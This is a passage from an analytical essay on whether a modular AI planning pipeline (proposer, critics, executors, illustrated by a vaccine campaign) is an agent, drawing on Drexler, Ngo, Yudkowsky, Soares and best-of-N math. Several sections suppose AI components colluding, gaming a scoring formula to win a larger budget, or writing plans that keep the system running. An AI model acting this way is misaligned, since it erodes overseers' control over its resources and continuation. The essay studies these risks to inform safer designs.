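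Flint suggests that changes like these may indicate something similar to an agent, because they let people choose a robust system's target. They do show that the pipeline's target is largely separable from its skill at planning. But a thermostat has the same property, since its dial changes the target, and with different connections it could control the water level in a tub.

Easy retargeting is also little evidence that a system would accept the change. Flint's robot counts as retargetable because altering some memory cells gives it a new goal. A cleverer robot might be just as easy to alter in that sense and still try to keep people away from its memory. If the official can easily make an edit, so can anyone else with access, even by a typing mistake.

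You could also manipulate the closed-loop version through its monitors. By under-reporting the doses given in a district, you could make the pipeline send extra vans there without changing the goal prompt or the formula, just as you can make a heating system overheat a room by tampering with its thermometer.

### How small a target, and does a ball count?

Flint gives no figure for how much smaller the target set has to be than the basin. A figure alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the relative sizes depend on how you describe the states. If you add a thousand spare variables to any program and have it reset them to zero at every step, its basin looks enormous and its target set hasn't grown, but the program is no better at anything useful. We could insist on the simplest adequate description, but people may disagree about which one that is.

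A fixed target set also counts every outcome as either a success or a failure, while the authority probably wants a scale. If the target is "at least 9,000 people vaccinated", then 8,999 is a failure and 10,000 is no better than 9,000. A critical review published with Flint's essay argues that a utility function, which gives every state a value, suits agents better. Flint partly concedes this in the liver example, where he notes that a bank balance has no upper limit and refers to a continuous gradient.

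A system that only preserves something is another difficult case. Suppose a capable AI's only aim is to keep a chess set undisturbed, and it drops that aim once anyone moves a piece. Its target states are the same as its starting states, so it seems not to count as an optimizer, for the same reason as the bottle cap. One possible reply is to include more of the room in the description of each state. States in which a hand is reaching for the board would then be in the basin but outside the target set, and the AI would move the world into the target set by stopping the hand.

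Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if you push it along the way. He accepts this because he thinks optimization comes in degrees. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball, but a robot built to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The vaccine campaign allows the same comparison. A region where clinics already help each other can absorb some breakdowns without the pipeline, so the pipeline's contribution is the extra breakdowns the region can absorb once it is running, although the neighbouring authority in the Frankfurt case would hide that contribution.

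The definition is hard to apply to optimizers that don't move step by step. A program could set 4*x*(*x*² − 2) to zero, solve the equation by algebra and print the positive root, with no running estimate to disturb. A single-round pipeline that scores all 16 plans at once is similar. Defenders of the definition can treat the computer's physical state as what moves, but then it is less clear what the basin is and why the target counts as a small part of it. Demski's category of selection fits both programs more naturally.

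The reviewer mainly objects that the class is too broad to be much use in thinking about AI risk. It includes spreading bacteria and runaway warming, and neither calls for the same precautions as a dangerous AI. The reviewer proposes that agency is optimization plus *learning*, meaning that an agent can steer many different worlds without being told beforehand which one it is in. Flint's example of an optimizing system that isn't an agent is a tree, and the reviewer asks for an example that is an AI system.

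The closed-loop pipeline may already be too adaptable for the reviewer's purposes, although it looks like a candidate. If it starts with the same goal and map in two regions, but one region has lost a bridge since the map was made, the monitors' reports will differ by week two, and so will the plans.

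## The view that it optimizes without being an agent

You can accept that the vaccine pipeline searches for good plans, and that its closed-loop version gets a campaign back on course after a truck breaks down, and still deny that it is an agent. Drexler holds roughly this view. He does not object to optimization itself, and a chapter of his 2019 report argues that strong optimization can constrain what an AI system does. He rejects the inference that because a system is very capable, it has goals of its own, keeps them from one task to the next and protects them. He applies this to the whole system as well as its components. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), an essay on his site AI Prospects, he writes that "neither the parts nor the whole" amount to a superintelligent AI.

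### Why capability need not bring wants

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, traces the expectation that intelligence comes with goals to natural selection. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an animal that can't keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so animals' mental capacities all developed to serve survival and reproduction. AI developers select other things, such as parameter settings that reduce error on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently and datasets that lead to useful behaviour. None of these criteria rewards a system for continuing to exist. He therefore expects "responsive agency" by default, in which a system applies its intelligence when given a task or a role and has no project of its own in between.

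This affects the argument, which Carlsmith also makes, that power helps with most objectives. Drexler points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this argument for systems that pursue final goals, and that many later writers dropped that condition. A system that only reasons about goals, as the proposer does when it plans a vaccine campaign, doesn't meet the condition.

He presents this as a claim about what happens by default. Goal-directed behaviour can still arise from what he calls contingent agency, which he says can come from reinforcement learning in an environment, imitation of the people in the training data, architectures that maintain goals, or economic pressure. He thinks developers can manage these risks because they depend on particular design choices.

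The argument is mostly about how training shapes individual models, but architecture and economic pressure can act on a whole pipeline. If health authorities renew contracts only for pipelines that hit their targets, they are selecting whole pipelines. Drexler compares selection for usefulness to the breeding of domestic animals, and he fears it will produce systems that are very good at giving people what they appear to want.

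Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recommended *Framework for a Hypercapable World* as a rough orientation. Some readers would like more detail on the composite case. One complained that the essay claims structured workflows can work without agents but never returns to the point.

### Four components of agency

In *Decomposing Agency* (2024), Cotton-Barratt and a co-author name four things they expect an agent to have. Goals are what it acts to achieve. Implementation capacity is its ability to act in the world. Situational awareness is its understanding of the parts of the world that matter to its goals. Planning capacity is its ability to choose actions that serve those goals, given that understanding. For example, someone making tea wants the tea, has hands, knows where the kettle is, and decides to go downstairs and switch it on.

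In a person the four are tangled together, but separate parties can supply them. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals. For planning capacity, the essay suggests a function:

plan = *P*(situation, goal)

The goal is an input, and the definition doesn't require *P* to have one of its own. This is probably the most precise way to state the claim that a system can plan without wanting anything.

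The vaccine pipeline divides up as follows.

| Component | Advisory version | Closed-loop version |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The official's prompt and her judgement | The prompt and the scoring formula |
| Situational awareness | Map, last year's report, the official's experience | Map, last year's report, the monitors' reports |
| Planning capacity | Proposer, critics and official | Proposer, critics and scoring program |
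| Implementation capacity | Executors | Executors |

No component has all four, but that doesn't imply that the assembly isn't an agent, and Cotton-Barratt and his co-author don't claim it does. They call such assemblies "decomposed agents", and their familiar examples include firms and countries. A year later, one of them remarked that the essay contains many more questions than answers. Both columns of the table are full, so anything that keeps the pipeline from being an agent must lie in how the components connect or in what they are like.

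### Goals arrive as prompts

An agent has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because the goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it. Drexler wants to remove this resistance. When the official edits the goal in the prompt, nothing in the proposer is supposed to have a reason to preserve the earlier wording. In his 2025 essays he adds that corrigibility, a system's openness to correction, is no special problem, since any sensible plan includes ways to revise it. That doesn't seem to follow, because a plan can schedule a weekly review of the van routes without letting anyone change the target.

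Roman Leventov, an independent researcher, disputed the main claim of Drexler's post in a comment. He wrote that cognitive science gives no advance reason to think that a system with many components won't defend its goals, and that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies can be notoriously hard to redirect. He wanted someone to analyse concrete architectures before accepting Drexler's claim. He also wondered whether people would even want a civilisation's most powerful intelligence to change its goals easily.

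One answer is that corporations resist change because their members have jobs and status to lose, and a frozen proposer has neither. That explains the ant colony less well, since no ant understands what the colony is doing. The iterated pipeline behaves a little like the colony, because low scores can undo an edit to the proposer's prompt even though no component is trying to defend the old target. Stored memory could also carry an old objective into a new campaign.

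Drexler's mechanism also assumes that the prompt contains the only goal that affects the plan. Cotton-Barratt and his co-author themselves question this assumption. They see no obstacle in principle to a planner without ulterior motives, because people can work out how they would break into a house without wanting to do it. But they concede that it may be difficult in practice to build a strong general planner without accidentally including something goal-directed, and that people may worry that developers have inserted motives of their own.

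They distinguish ulterior motives from plain bias. A proposer that never suggests breaking the law offers a narrower range of plans, but they think such a constraint is unlikely to turn into power-seeking. It would be more worrying if the proposer wrote every vaccine plan so that the authority would depend on the proposer again next year.

### The pipeline throws away most plans

Drexler wants plans that carry no commitment to act, which he calls "information artifacts". The proposer does nothing to get the 15 losing vaccine plans adopted, because getting any of them adopted was never its goal.

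Discarding plans doesn't show that the pipeline isn't an agent, because any agent that deliberates also discards plans. A chess program rejects thousands of lines of play before it moves, and nobody concludes from this that it isn't trying to win. The discarded drafts are mostly evidence about the proposer rather than the pipeline, which commits to one plan and carries it out over six weeks.

Discarding plans may be more valuable as a safeguard. Drexler acknowledges that language models learn from the writing of people who want power and survival, and can reproduce those patterns when the context triggers them. Suppose each vaccine plan has a one in ten chance of containing a harmful element for this reason. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 16 plans contain one is one in 10¹⁶, so competent critics will almost certainly have a clean plan to choose. But if the harmful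 element comes from a tendency in the model's weights that affects either every plan or none, the probability is still one in ten. Drawing 16 plans from one model with different random seeds could easily be closer to the second case, which is a reason to use several models as proposers.

### Tasks have budgets and end dates

Budgets and deadlines are meant to prevent the open-ended pursuit of a goal. A system whose goal is to vaccinate as many people as it can, indefinitely, can always use more money and influence. If its task ends after six weeks and has a fixed budget, it has much less reason to accumulate either. The same limits could seemingly be put on a single agent, and Leventov asked what would stop anyone from doing so.

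Nor does a budget remove the incentive to escape it. Another reader of Drexler's post objected that even if every component is mostly aligned with people's wishes, the system as a whole is under "immense optimization pressure" to get a larger budget. The health authority's formula shows how this could happen. With *a* = 20 and *b* = 1, the mobile clinics lead with 7,400 points. Suppose the proposer adds a request for extra government money to the pharmacy plan, to pay for evening opening. If the plan now costs 110% of the original budget, reaches 9,800 people and puts 100 doses at risk, it scores

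9,800 − (20 × 110) − 100 = 7,500

and wins. The formula counts money as a cost but doesn't forbid the pipeline to ask for more of it. The authority could add a rule that rejects any plan above 100%. In that case the rule provides the protection, and it would work equally well on a single agent.

An end date limits the system less in the jointly trained version, because the proposer's weights carry over to the next campaign. Drexler's partial answer is that when a fleet of systems shares parameter updates based on pooled experience, knowledge and skill continue without any individual needing to survive. He also argues that rewards in reinforcement learning adjust parameters and don't add up to something the system is trying to collect, so training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often. By the same reasoning, a proposer that has learned to win selections needn't want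 more campaigns. But this argument is about what training tends to produce, and a deadline doesn't strengthen it.

### Plans that others can read

A single agent could keep its plan hidden in its activations, the numbers passing through a network as it runs. But for a plan to be carried out, the proposer has to write it down, because software that books vans can't use the proposer's activations. Drexler adds, with caveats, that people may be able to read the written plan too.

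Leventov hoped that designers of single agents would also make them write out their plans, and thought it would be crazy to assume otherwise. In either case, he considered a written plan insufficient evidence that the plan isn't deceptive, and thought people should also examine the activations that produced it. Someone can read an instruction such as "send van 6 to the northern depot at seven each morning" without learning why the proposer chose that depot. Even someone who understood every component would have to work out how the components behave together.

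The pipeline has one advantage that Leventov overlooks in the reply. A single agent could write one plan for the official and follow another, but the vaccine executors have only the written plan to follow. Anything the proposer leaves out doesn't happen unless an executor adds it. So the text is a fairly reliable guide to the actions, though not to the reasons behind them.

### No part holds the goal, the plan and the means

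Drexler's division of roles is supposed to prevent any one system from acting on a goal of its own. A proposer with an ulterior motive doesn't control any vans. One reader commented on Drexler's post that a different AI carries out the final plan, so the AI that wrote it can't hijack the work for its own ends. The executors do control vans, but their authority and resources are limited.

The division gives less protection if the components collude. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints Drexler's 2019 argument that designers can prevent collusion. He thinks it is easiest among a few similar actors who communicate freely, see one another's actions and repeatedly make decisions together. It is harder among many different actors with opposed objectives and few channels between them, especially if each decision is a single move. He says designers have practical reasons to prefer the second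 arrangement anyway. For example, varied proposers give better answers, and critics are more useful when their job is to find faults.

The single-round vaccine pipeline fits Drexler's conditions fairly well, provided its critics aren't copies of the proposer. The iterated version fits them less well, because the proposer receives the critics' comments and scores after every round and can respond to them. Drexler also recommends applying fixed models to a series of problems so that each decision doesn't depend on earlier ones, and joint training gives this up entirely. The components wouldn't necessarily collude, but his argument is less reassuring about the later versions than about the single-round one.

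Leventov agreed that collusion isn't guaranteed, but said that Drexler hadn't ruled it out. He thought it just as fair to say that people may have only one chance to deploy a generally intelligent open agency. He also thought a system could drift towards harmful results even when every component was well behaved, as when good people make up a misaligned corporation.

A participant in the discussion of *Decomposing Agency* gave the simpler example of an oracle, which only answers questions, connected to something that acts on the answers to keep some quantity steady in an area such as content recommendation. With enough optimization power, the combination could cause strange and harmful distortions, even though it has no drive to preserve itself and little awareness of its situation. The example supports Drexler's claim that strong optimization doesn't require an organism-like agent, but it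 also means that a pipeline could be unsafe even if it isn't an agent.

Separating the components may also make a system less capable. Another commenter on that essay argued that situational awareness depends on goals, because an effective agent plans how to find out what it needs to know. For example, a proposer working on vaccinations for over-65s might need to ask which care homes have room for a mobile clinic, because last year's report doesn't include that information. The commenter expected components that developed together to work better than ones chosen separately, though it was hard to say by how much.

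That could tempt developers to merge the roles. Drexler thinks merging them would have serious drawbacks and would not really make the system simpler, while Leventov thinks closer study might show the reverse. In a correction in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 208*, the researcher Richard Ngo contrasted the unified AI systems he expects with Drexler's modular ones. Nate Soares, whom Drexler quotes, doubts that dividing the work among services avoids the central problem.

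### What a single agent could share

Some of these differences don't matter in principle, because a single agent could have the same features and still be a single agent. It could have a budget, a deadline and a requirement to write out its plans, or it could draft 16 plans and discard 15. These features are good engineering for either design, but a pipeline may make them easier to enforce, because software between the proposer and the executors can block a plan that breaks the rules.

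Goals given in prompts are harder to classify. People also give goals to single agents in prompts, so this can't be what distinguishes the pipeline from an agent. A system that kept nothing of the old goal once the prompt changed, and had no other underlying goal, would differ in principle from the unitary agent that Drexler describes. But we can't tell from a diagram of the pipeline whether the proposer is like this. It depends on what training produced, and someone would have to test for it.

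The separation of goal, plan and means is different, because a unitary agent can't have it. It also forces the executors to follow the written plan. But it only distinguishes the pipeline from a unitary agent, and the pipeline could still be a composite agent, like the firms and countries in *Decomposing Agency*.

The case against calling it an agent is strongest for the advisory version, in which an official supplies the goal and makes the final choice. She is the obvious agent there, and the pipeline is a very good tool. In the single-round version, the constants *a* and *b* replace her judgement, but the program applies them only once. The closed-loop version keeps applying them for six weeks, whether or not anyone would still choose the same trade-off.

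## The view that dividing the roles leaves the agent in place

A person has separate parts for seeing, planning and moving, and nobody doubts that people are agents because of this. Several researchers think the same about the pipeline, and suspect that Drexler has only named the parts of an agent. They make three arguments, which support rather different conclusions. The first starts from what a good plan is, the second from systems that everybody already treats as single agents, and the third from what happens when organisations compete.

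### A search for plans that work

In September 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated in writing how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Much of the exchange concerned whether an AI could be very good at solving problems without being much of an agent. Ngo suggested a system that makes better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select the plans people saw. He said that if a superintelligence designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or people retype them into an email.

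We can set out his argument like this:

1. A plan for a hard task is good only if carrying it out would lead, through a complicated world, to an outcome that scores well.
2. Most possible plans would fail, so anything that reliably produces good ones is in effect searching through plans and scoring their results.
3. The danger that people associate with agents comes from a strong search of this kind, whichever parts run it and whoever carries out the plan.
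4. So dividing the work among proposers, critics and executors leaves the danger in place.

To show how little the danger depends on the mechanism, Yudkowsky imagined a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind and emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. Its outputs would be at least as dangerous as an AI's, because which outputs lead to more paperclips is a fact about the world. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised dialogue with John Wentworth, makes a similar point without a machine. It considers a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Even before anyone chooses a plan, most of those near the top would involve acquiring resources in ways that people wouldn't like. The Wentworth of the dialogue suspects that people picture an oracle writing 100 plans, about half of them reasonable.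 He thinks the space of plans is so large that finding an acceptable one is the hard part.

The disagreement is over how much a program's last step matters. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a tool as software that calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then summarises the calculation for a person. An agent makes the same calculation but then executes the action. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quotes this passage to dispute it. The single-round vaccine pipeline fits Karnofsky's description of an agent. The advisory version stops earlier than his tool does, since nothing in it adds up the critics' three estimates. Karnofsky thought the last step made the difference, and that programmers could nearly always choose whether the software summarised the calculation or executed the action. Yudkowsky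 thinks the calculation already contains most of what matters.

Yudkowsky conceded to Ngo that it would be coherent to design a system that plans for hypothetical situations, finding what would work there without trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. He thought such a system would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous, and doubted that training would reliably produce it. He also pointed out that anyone could give the planner the actual world as its hypothetical. The health authority does this when it supplies its real map and budget, so the vans will go where the plan sends them even if the proposer is as indifferent as Drexler hopes.

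Yudkowsky hasn't shown that the pipeline is an agent, though. He warned against looking for a deep difference in agency between the two planners, since changing the input is enough to turn one into the other. If he is right, we should care less whether the pipeline is an agent. To show that it is one, he would also need the premise that anything that steers the world by searching for effective plans is an agent, and Drexler rejects that premise.

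The argument also applies almost equally to all five versions, because they all look for plans that would work. They differ in how hard they search. Yudkowsky observed that people could run the game-playing system MuZero at a greater search depth, but not GPT-3. He expected the first really dangerous AI to be one that becomes more dangerous when somebody turns up a dial. A pipeline adds such a dial to a language model, because the authority could ask for 16,000 plans instead of 16, or run 100 rounds.

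It isn't clear how hard a task has to be before the argument applies. Ngo, commenting on the dialogue with Wentworth, replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. He thought the argument clearly failed for chess and was willing to grant it for the galaxy. But its structure is the same in every case, so something else has to determine where it starts to hold. Another commenter guessed that tasks are safer when they are easier and more isolated from the real world. Delivering 10,000 vaccine doses requires extensive interaction with the world, but people have run such campaigns for decades without AI, and a good plan doesn't require a very strong search. Using the same pipeline to look for a cure for cancer would be a better test of Yudkowsky's claim.

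### Soares's dilemma and Drexler's answer

Nate Soares applied similar reasoning to Drexler's work in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He wrote this part as an exchange with an "Imaginary Eric" and apologised in advance for any misrepresentation of the real one. He expects splitting AI into separate services to have one of two results. Either the services lack the core of intelligence and are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem, which is the problem of getting a capable AI to pursue what people intend. He saw the proposal as an attempt to avoid that problem.

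Richard Ngo (2019) had put a similar dilemma to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also suggested that the general intelligence might be in an overseer service that developers train to allocate work to the others, because combining narrow services to do unfamiliar tasks requires a broad understanding of the world. The overseer would have to carry out and monitor complex plans, and its training would probably need arbitrarily long episodes. It would then lack the short time horizon that is supposed to keep the other services safe.

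The vaccine pipeline has no overseer of this kind, because its connecting software only follows a fixed sequence of steps. If the authority replaced that software with a trained model that decided which critics to consult, when to replan and which executors to use, that model would be a more plausible agent than the proposer. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to divide the overseer too. If so, their real disagreement would be over whether the divided version could compete.

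Drexler replied to Soares that he never proposed limiting the intelligence of the parts, and that his argument about preventing collusion already covers superintelligent ones. Davidad accepted that the planning stage of his own architecture would have enough general intelligence to raise Soares's worry, but said that the formal specification, and checking plans against it, would keep that stage aimed at the right objective. He didn't much mind the charge that he was working around the problem, because he was offering a compromise for a world short of time and didn't expect humanity to defer to the system forever.

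I think Drexler's answer rebuts the claim that one very intelligent part is enough by itself to recreate a unitary agent. But it depends on critics who can recognise a bad plan. If the proposer understands vaccine logistics far better than they do, the official won't learn much from their estimates about a plan that only looks safe, and the proposer will in practice decide what happens. More capable critics would help, but the authority would then have several powerful systems to align. None of them would have to be trustworthy alone, as long as they could catch one another's faults.

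### Plans too large to write in advance

Another of Soares's arguments concerns long tasks. Even a chess program can't give you all your moves at the start of a game, because it would need a reply to everything your opponent might do. The vaccine campaign has the same problem. Even if each day's report could only describe the campaign as on schedule, behind, or stopped, a plan with separate instructions for every possible sequence of reports over 42 days would need 3⁴² branches, or about 10²⁰.

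If you ask an oracle for such a plan, Soares expects it to find none, to run out of time and memory, or to return a plan that includes running a reasoner as events unfold. It could also ask for fresh observations and recommend only the next step. Whenever the result is useful, something has to keep thinking during the campaign, and he argues that whatever does this thinking is what people need to align.

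This argument distinguishes between the versions much better than the argument from plans does. The advisory, single-round and iterated versions finish planning before the first van leaves, and their instructions cover only foreseen breakdowns. The closed-loop version keeps reasoning after the vans leave. If Soares is right, the first three versions can't complete a sufficiently unpredictable task alone, so they aren't safer ways of doing the same job.

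The separate parts can still carry out a long task with help, for example from an official who follows the monitors' reports and asks for new plans. The authority could also ask the proposer afresh every week and judge each answer separately. A proposer that answers "what should we do now?" six times doesn't need to care how the campaign ends. So Soares gives a good reason to think that something must reason throughout a long task, but he needs a further argument to show that it must be a single AI or that it will protect its goal.

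The pipeline might also recommend its own continued use. *Tools want to become agents* makes this point about a tool AI that has to find the best plan within its controller's resources, since one of those resources is the AI itself. Take the school plan, which scored 7,200 with *a* = 20 and *b* = 1. Suppose the proposer adds an instruction to run the pipeline again every morning, and the critics estimate that this would cost another 2% of the budget and halve the doses at risk to 400. The new score is

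9,000 − (20 × 52) − 400 = 7,560

which beats the mobile clinics' 7,400. The single-round version would then have turned itself into something close to the closed-loop version, without any part wanting to stay in use. In the advisory version the official would see the instruction and could refuse it.

### AlphaZero and the brain

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, is a propose-and-select system. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A hand-written search uses both. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

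*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average estimate found so far after that move, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of times the search has tried any move from the position, *n* is the number of times it has tried this one, and *c* is a weight, which we can set to 1. The second term steers the search towards moves that the network gives a high probability and that have been tried few times so far.

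Suppose the search has tried one move 12 times and another 4 times. The network gave the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.2, but the positions that followed have had average values of 0.1 and 0.3. The formula gives about 0.28 for the first move and 0.46 for the second, so the search tries the second again, even though the network gave the first a higher probability. In a match, AlphaZero plays whichever move its search tried most often.

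Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI safety research, proposed a similar division in people in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). In his model, a thought generator, largely in the cortex, produces a thought such as "I'll get up and go for a run". Thought assessors predict its consequences for the body and its drives. Older structures in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine those predictions with signals such as hunger or pain and judge the thought. If they judge it good, it persists and may lead to action. Otherwise, another thought replaces it. Like the three vaccine critics, the assessors supply several estimates that another part has to combine.

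AlphaZero is one player, though it has separate parts for proposing and evaluating. A person is one agent, though Byrnes's model divides the brain in the same way. So separating those parts can't by itself stop a system from being an agent. Byrnes's model is a hypothesis and may be wrong, but the argument depends less on whether it is true than on whether we would still regard people as agents if neuroscientists confirmed it, and we would.

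Ngo used brains in a similar way. He wrote that Drexler needs each service to perform a specific, known task, because otherwise we could call each lobe of the brain a "service" and the combination would be unsafe in all the standard ways. Yudkowsky warned against inspecting the parts one at a time. A cat's visual cortex plausibly does little or no searching, but the whole cat still finds ways to catch mice as circumstances change. By the same reasoning, the pipeline could have a goal even if the proposer has none.

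Still, the argument shows only that separating the roles isn't enough to rule out agency. A court also has people who propose verdicts and people who choose between them, and we don't usually regard it as a single agent. To find out whether the vaccine pipeline is more like AlphaZero or the court, we have to look at what AlphaZero and brains have besides divided roles.

Systems such as AlphaZero and the brain in Byrnes's model apply their own selection rule, without waiting for someone outside to choose, and then choose again using the result of the last choice. Learning has also fitted their parts to one another. After AlphaZero plays practice games, training adjusts its network so that its move probabilities match how often the search tried each move and its estimates match who won. The suggestions and the evaluations therefore come to serve the same end. In Byrnes's model, the brain's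 judgements similarly shape which thoughts the generator produces later.

| System | Selects by its own rule | Chooses again after acting | Selections have trained the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero in a match | Yes | Yes | Yes, before the match |
| A person, in Byrnes's model | Yes | Yes | Yes, throughout life |
| Advisory | Only if we include the official | No | No |
| Single-round | Yes | No | No |
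| Iterated | Yes | No, only after scoring | No |
| Closed-loop | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jointly trained | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The advisory version has none of these features unless we count the official as part of it, while the closed-loop version has two. Yudkowsky's example of a cat gives a reason to take the last column seriously. He said that when the cat misses a mouse, the failure may adjust bits of its brain, and that to the extent such failures don't change a part, that part isn't in the mouse-catching loop. By this test, the frozen proposer is outside the loop even in the closed-loop version, although the pipeline needs its plans. Joint training brings the proposer into the loop.

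AlphaZero is an agent in a rather thin sense, since its objective concerns only the board and it does nothing to stop you from unplugging the computer. A pipeline that resembles it could work on a six-week task and need not aim to continue afterwards. People do want to keep going, but Drexler would attribute that to natural selection rather than to the way their brains divide up the work. What worries me is that the pipeline has a wider range of actions. No legal chess move affects AlphaZero's power supply, whereas a vaccine plan can include a request for a larger budget or another year's contract.

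### What competition would build

The remaining argument is a prediction about what people will build. Its premises are that a person in the loop slows the process and eventually adds more mistakes than she prevents, and that organisations under competition will remove such sources of delay and error. The conclusion is that pipelines which start out advisory will become closed loops. All of this could be true without the advisory version being an agent.

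Ngo described a company in which one AI recommends strategy, another implements it, and the chief executive can no longer improve on the work of either. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and the narrow systems consolidate into one that makes decisions and takes actions, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

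Gwern supports the first premise with Amdahl's law, which limits how much improving one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. For the vaccine campaign, suppose that replanning takes ten hours, of which the official needs nine. Removing her would save nine times as much time as making the software instant. But if the authority replans once a week, her nine hours are only about 5% of the week, so it has little to gain by removing her, while a trading firm has a lot to gain by removing its overseer. Drexler mostly had slow, large projects in mind, where the pressure to remove the human is weakest.

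Gwern's example of advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs, is closer to the advisory version. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players who were not even grandmasters left most of the play to the program and picked among the moves it suggested. Gwern writes that by around 2007 players increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, even clicks on the wrong square, and that people now mostly prepare openings. The human role of choosing among the program's suggestions was therefore temporary.

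Unlike chess, though, the vaccine campaign has no fixed goal. A chess player who picks a worse move than the program's has made a mistake, but an official who picks the cheaper plan and reaches 1,500 fewer people may not have, because her judgement helps determine what counts as a good campaign. Competition gives the authority a stronger reason to automate the response to a broken truck at three in the morning than to automate the trade-off between money and people, although an authority in a hurry might automate both.

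Gwern also argues that an agent can never be worse than a tool, given enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because it can always refrain from acting. Similarly, the closed-loop version can always keep its first plan, so replanning should make it at least as good as the iterated version, but only if the reports it receives are accurate. A false report that pharmacies have stopped vaccinating could lead the pipeline to abandon a plan that was working. Gwern further claims that acting makes a system more intelligent, since it can choose which data to learn from. For example, the closed-loop version could try pharmacies in one district in the first week just to find out how many people come.

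*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are already trying to make their systems agentic because customers want it. It also claims that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. If so, an authority that buys a better proposer could end up with a more agent-like one, even if nothing else in the pipeline changes.

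Competition might also push developers to merge the parts. Ngo pointed out that training a whole system end to end often beats hand-designed divisions, because people don't understand the best ways to represent a problem. He thought it would be very uncompetitive to insist on roles and interfaces that people can specify, or even understand, though he didn't object to modules themselves. Many services would also need the same abilities, which makes one shared system more efficient. Merging the pipeline's parts would mean letting the proposer and the critics exchange activations instead of written plans, and tuning them together on past campaigns. Drexler expected little demand for such unified systems, because he thought combinations of services would do the work as well or better.

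Soares thinks systems that combine the roles will end the world before people working with systems that separate them can save it. Ngo judged a superintelligence made of services significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, but he doubted that people could rely on global coordination to stop others from building unified agents.

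## How much of the result the evaluator determines

All four positions assume that the evaluator's choice matters. A reader of Drexler's post on open agencies doubted that it matters very much. The reader argued that a plan for an advanced task would be at least kilobytes long and take people time to evaluate, and guessed that they could consider no more than about four billion plans. Choosing one of four billion plans is like answering 32 yes-or-no questions, because 2³² is about four billion, so the choice conveys at most 32 bits, or 4 bytes, about what people want. A four-kilobyte plan contains about 32,000 bits, so the proposer has supplied nearly all of them.

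If that is right, it seems odd to call the evaluator's criterion the objective of the whole pipeline. Four billion plans was also a generous guess, since the vaccine official would need 38,000 years to read them all at five minutes each. She actually gets 16, so her choice conveys 4 bits.

But bits measure how far a choice narrows the options, not how much depends on it. Choosing between the school plan and the mobile clinics takes one bit, which decides whether the campaign uses 50% or 90% of the budget. Thousands of other bits specify street addresses and the wording of appointment letters. The objection also concerns only the evaluator's share in the result. The official's wishes reach the plan through the prompt too, which can contain far more than 32 bits, so people may have more say than that share suggests.

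To measure the evaluator's share, we can compare what the pipeline produces with what the proposer would have produced if nobody had selected anything.

### What one choice among 16 can change

Machine-learning researchers call the single-round procedure best-of-N sampling: draw N outputs from a model, score them and keep the best. There is a simple limit on what it can do. Take any class of plans, such as those that move doses by river ferry, and let *p* be the probability that a single draft belongs to it. The pipeline can only choose a ferry plan if at least one of the N drafts is a ferry plan. If the drafts are independent, the probability of that is

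1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≤ N × *p*

So selecting one of N drafts can make any class of plans at most N times as likely as it was in a single draft. The derivation doesn't depend on how the evaluator chooses, so the limit is the same for a perfect critic, a careless one and an official who chooses by personal preference.

Suppose one draft in 1,000 uses the ferry. With 16 drafts, the pipeline will choose a ferry plan at most 1.6% of the time, however highly the critics score ferry plans. If one draft in ten uses the ferry, critics that always score ferry plans highest can raise that to 81%. The evaluator therefore has much more influence over options that the proposer often suggests than over those it rarely suggests.

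The limit works in only one direction, though. It restricts how much more likely selection can make a plan, but selection can make a plan almost impossible. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each output. If *F* is the probability that a fresh draft scores no higher than a given plan, and *G* is the probability that it scores strictly lower, the pipeline chooses that plan with probability

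*F*ᴺ − *G*ᴺ

When the proposer could write a great many different plans, selecting the best of N drafts multiplies the probability of a plan that beats a fraction *u* of all drafts by about N × *u*ᴺ⁻¹. With 16 drafts, the factor is 16 for the very best plans, 1 at the 83rd percentile and about 1/2,000 at the median. The pipeline chooses a plan from the worse half only if all 16 drafts come from that half, which happens on average once in 65,536 runs. So if you know the authority's formula but haven't seen the drafts, you can predict much more reliably which plans the pipeline won't choose than which one it will.

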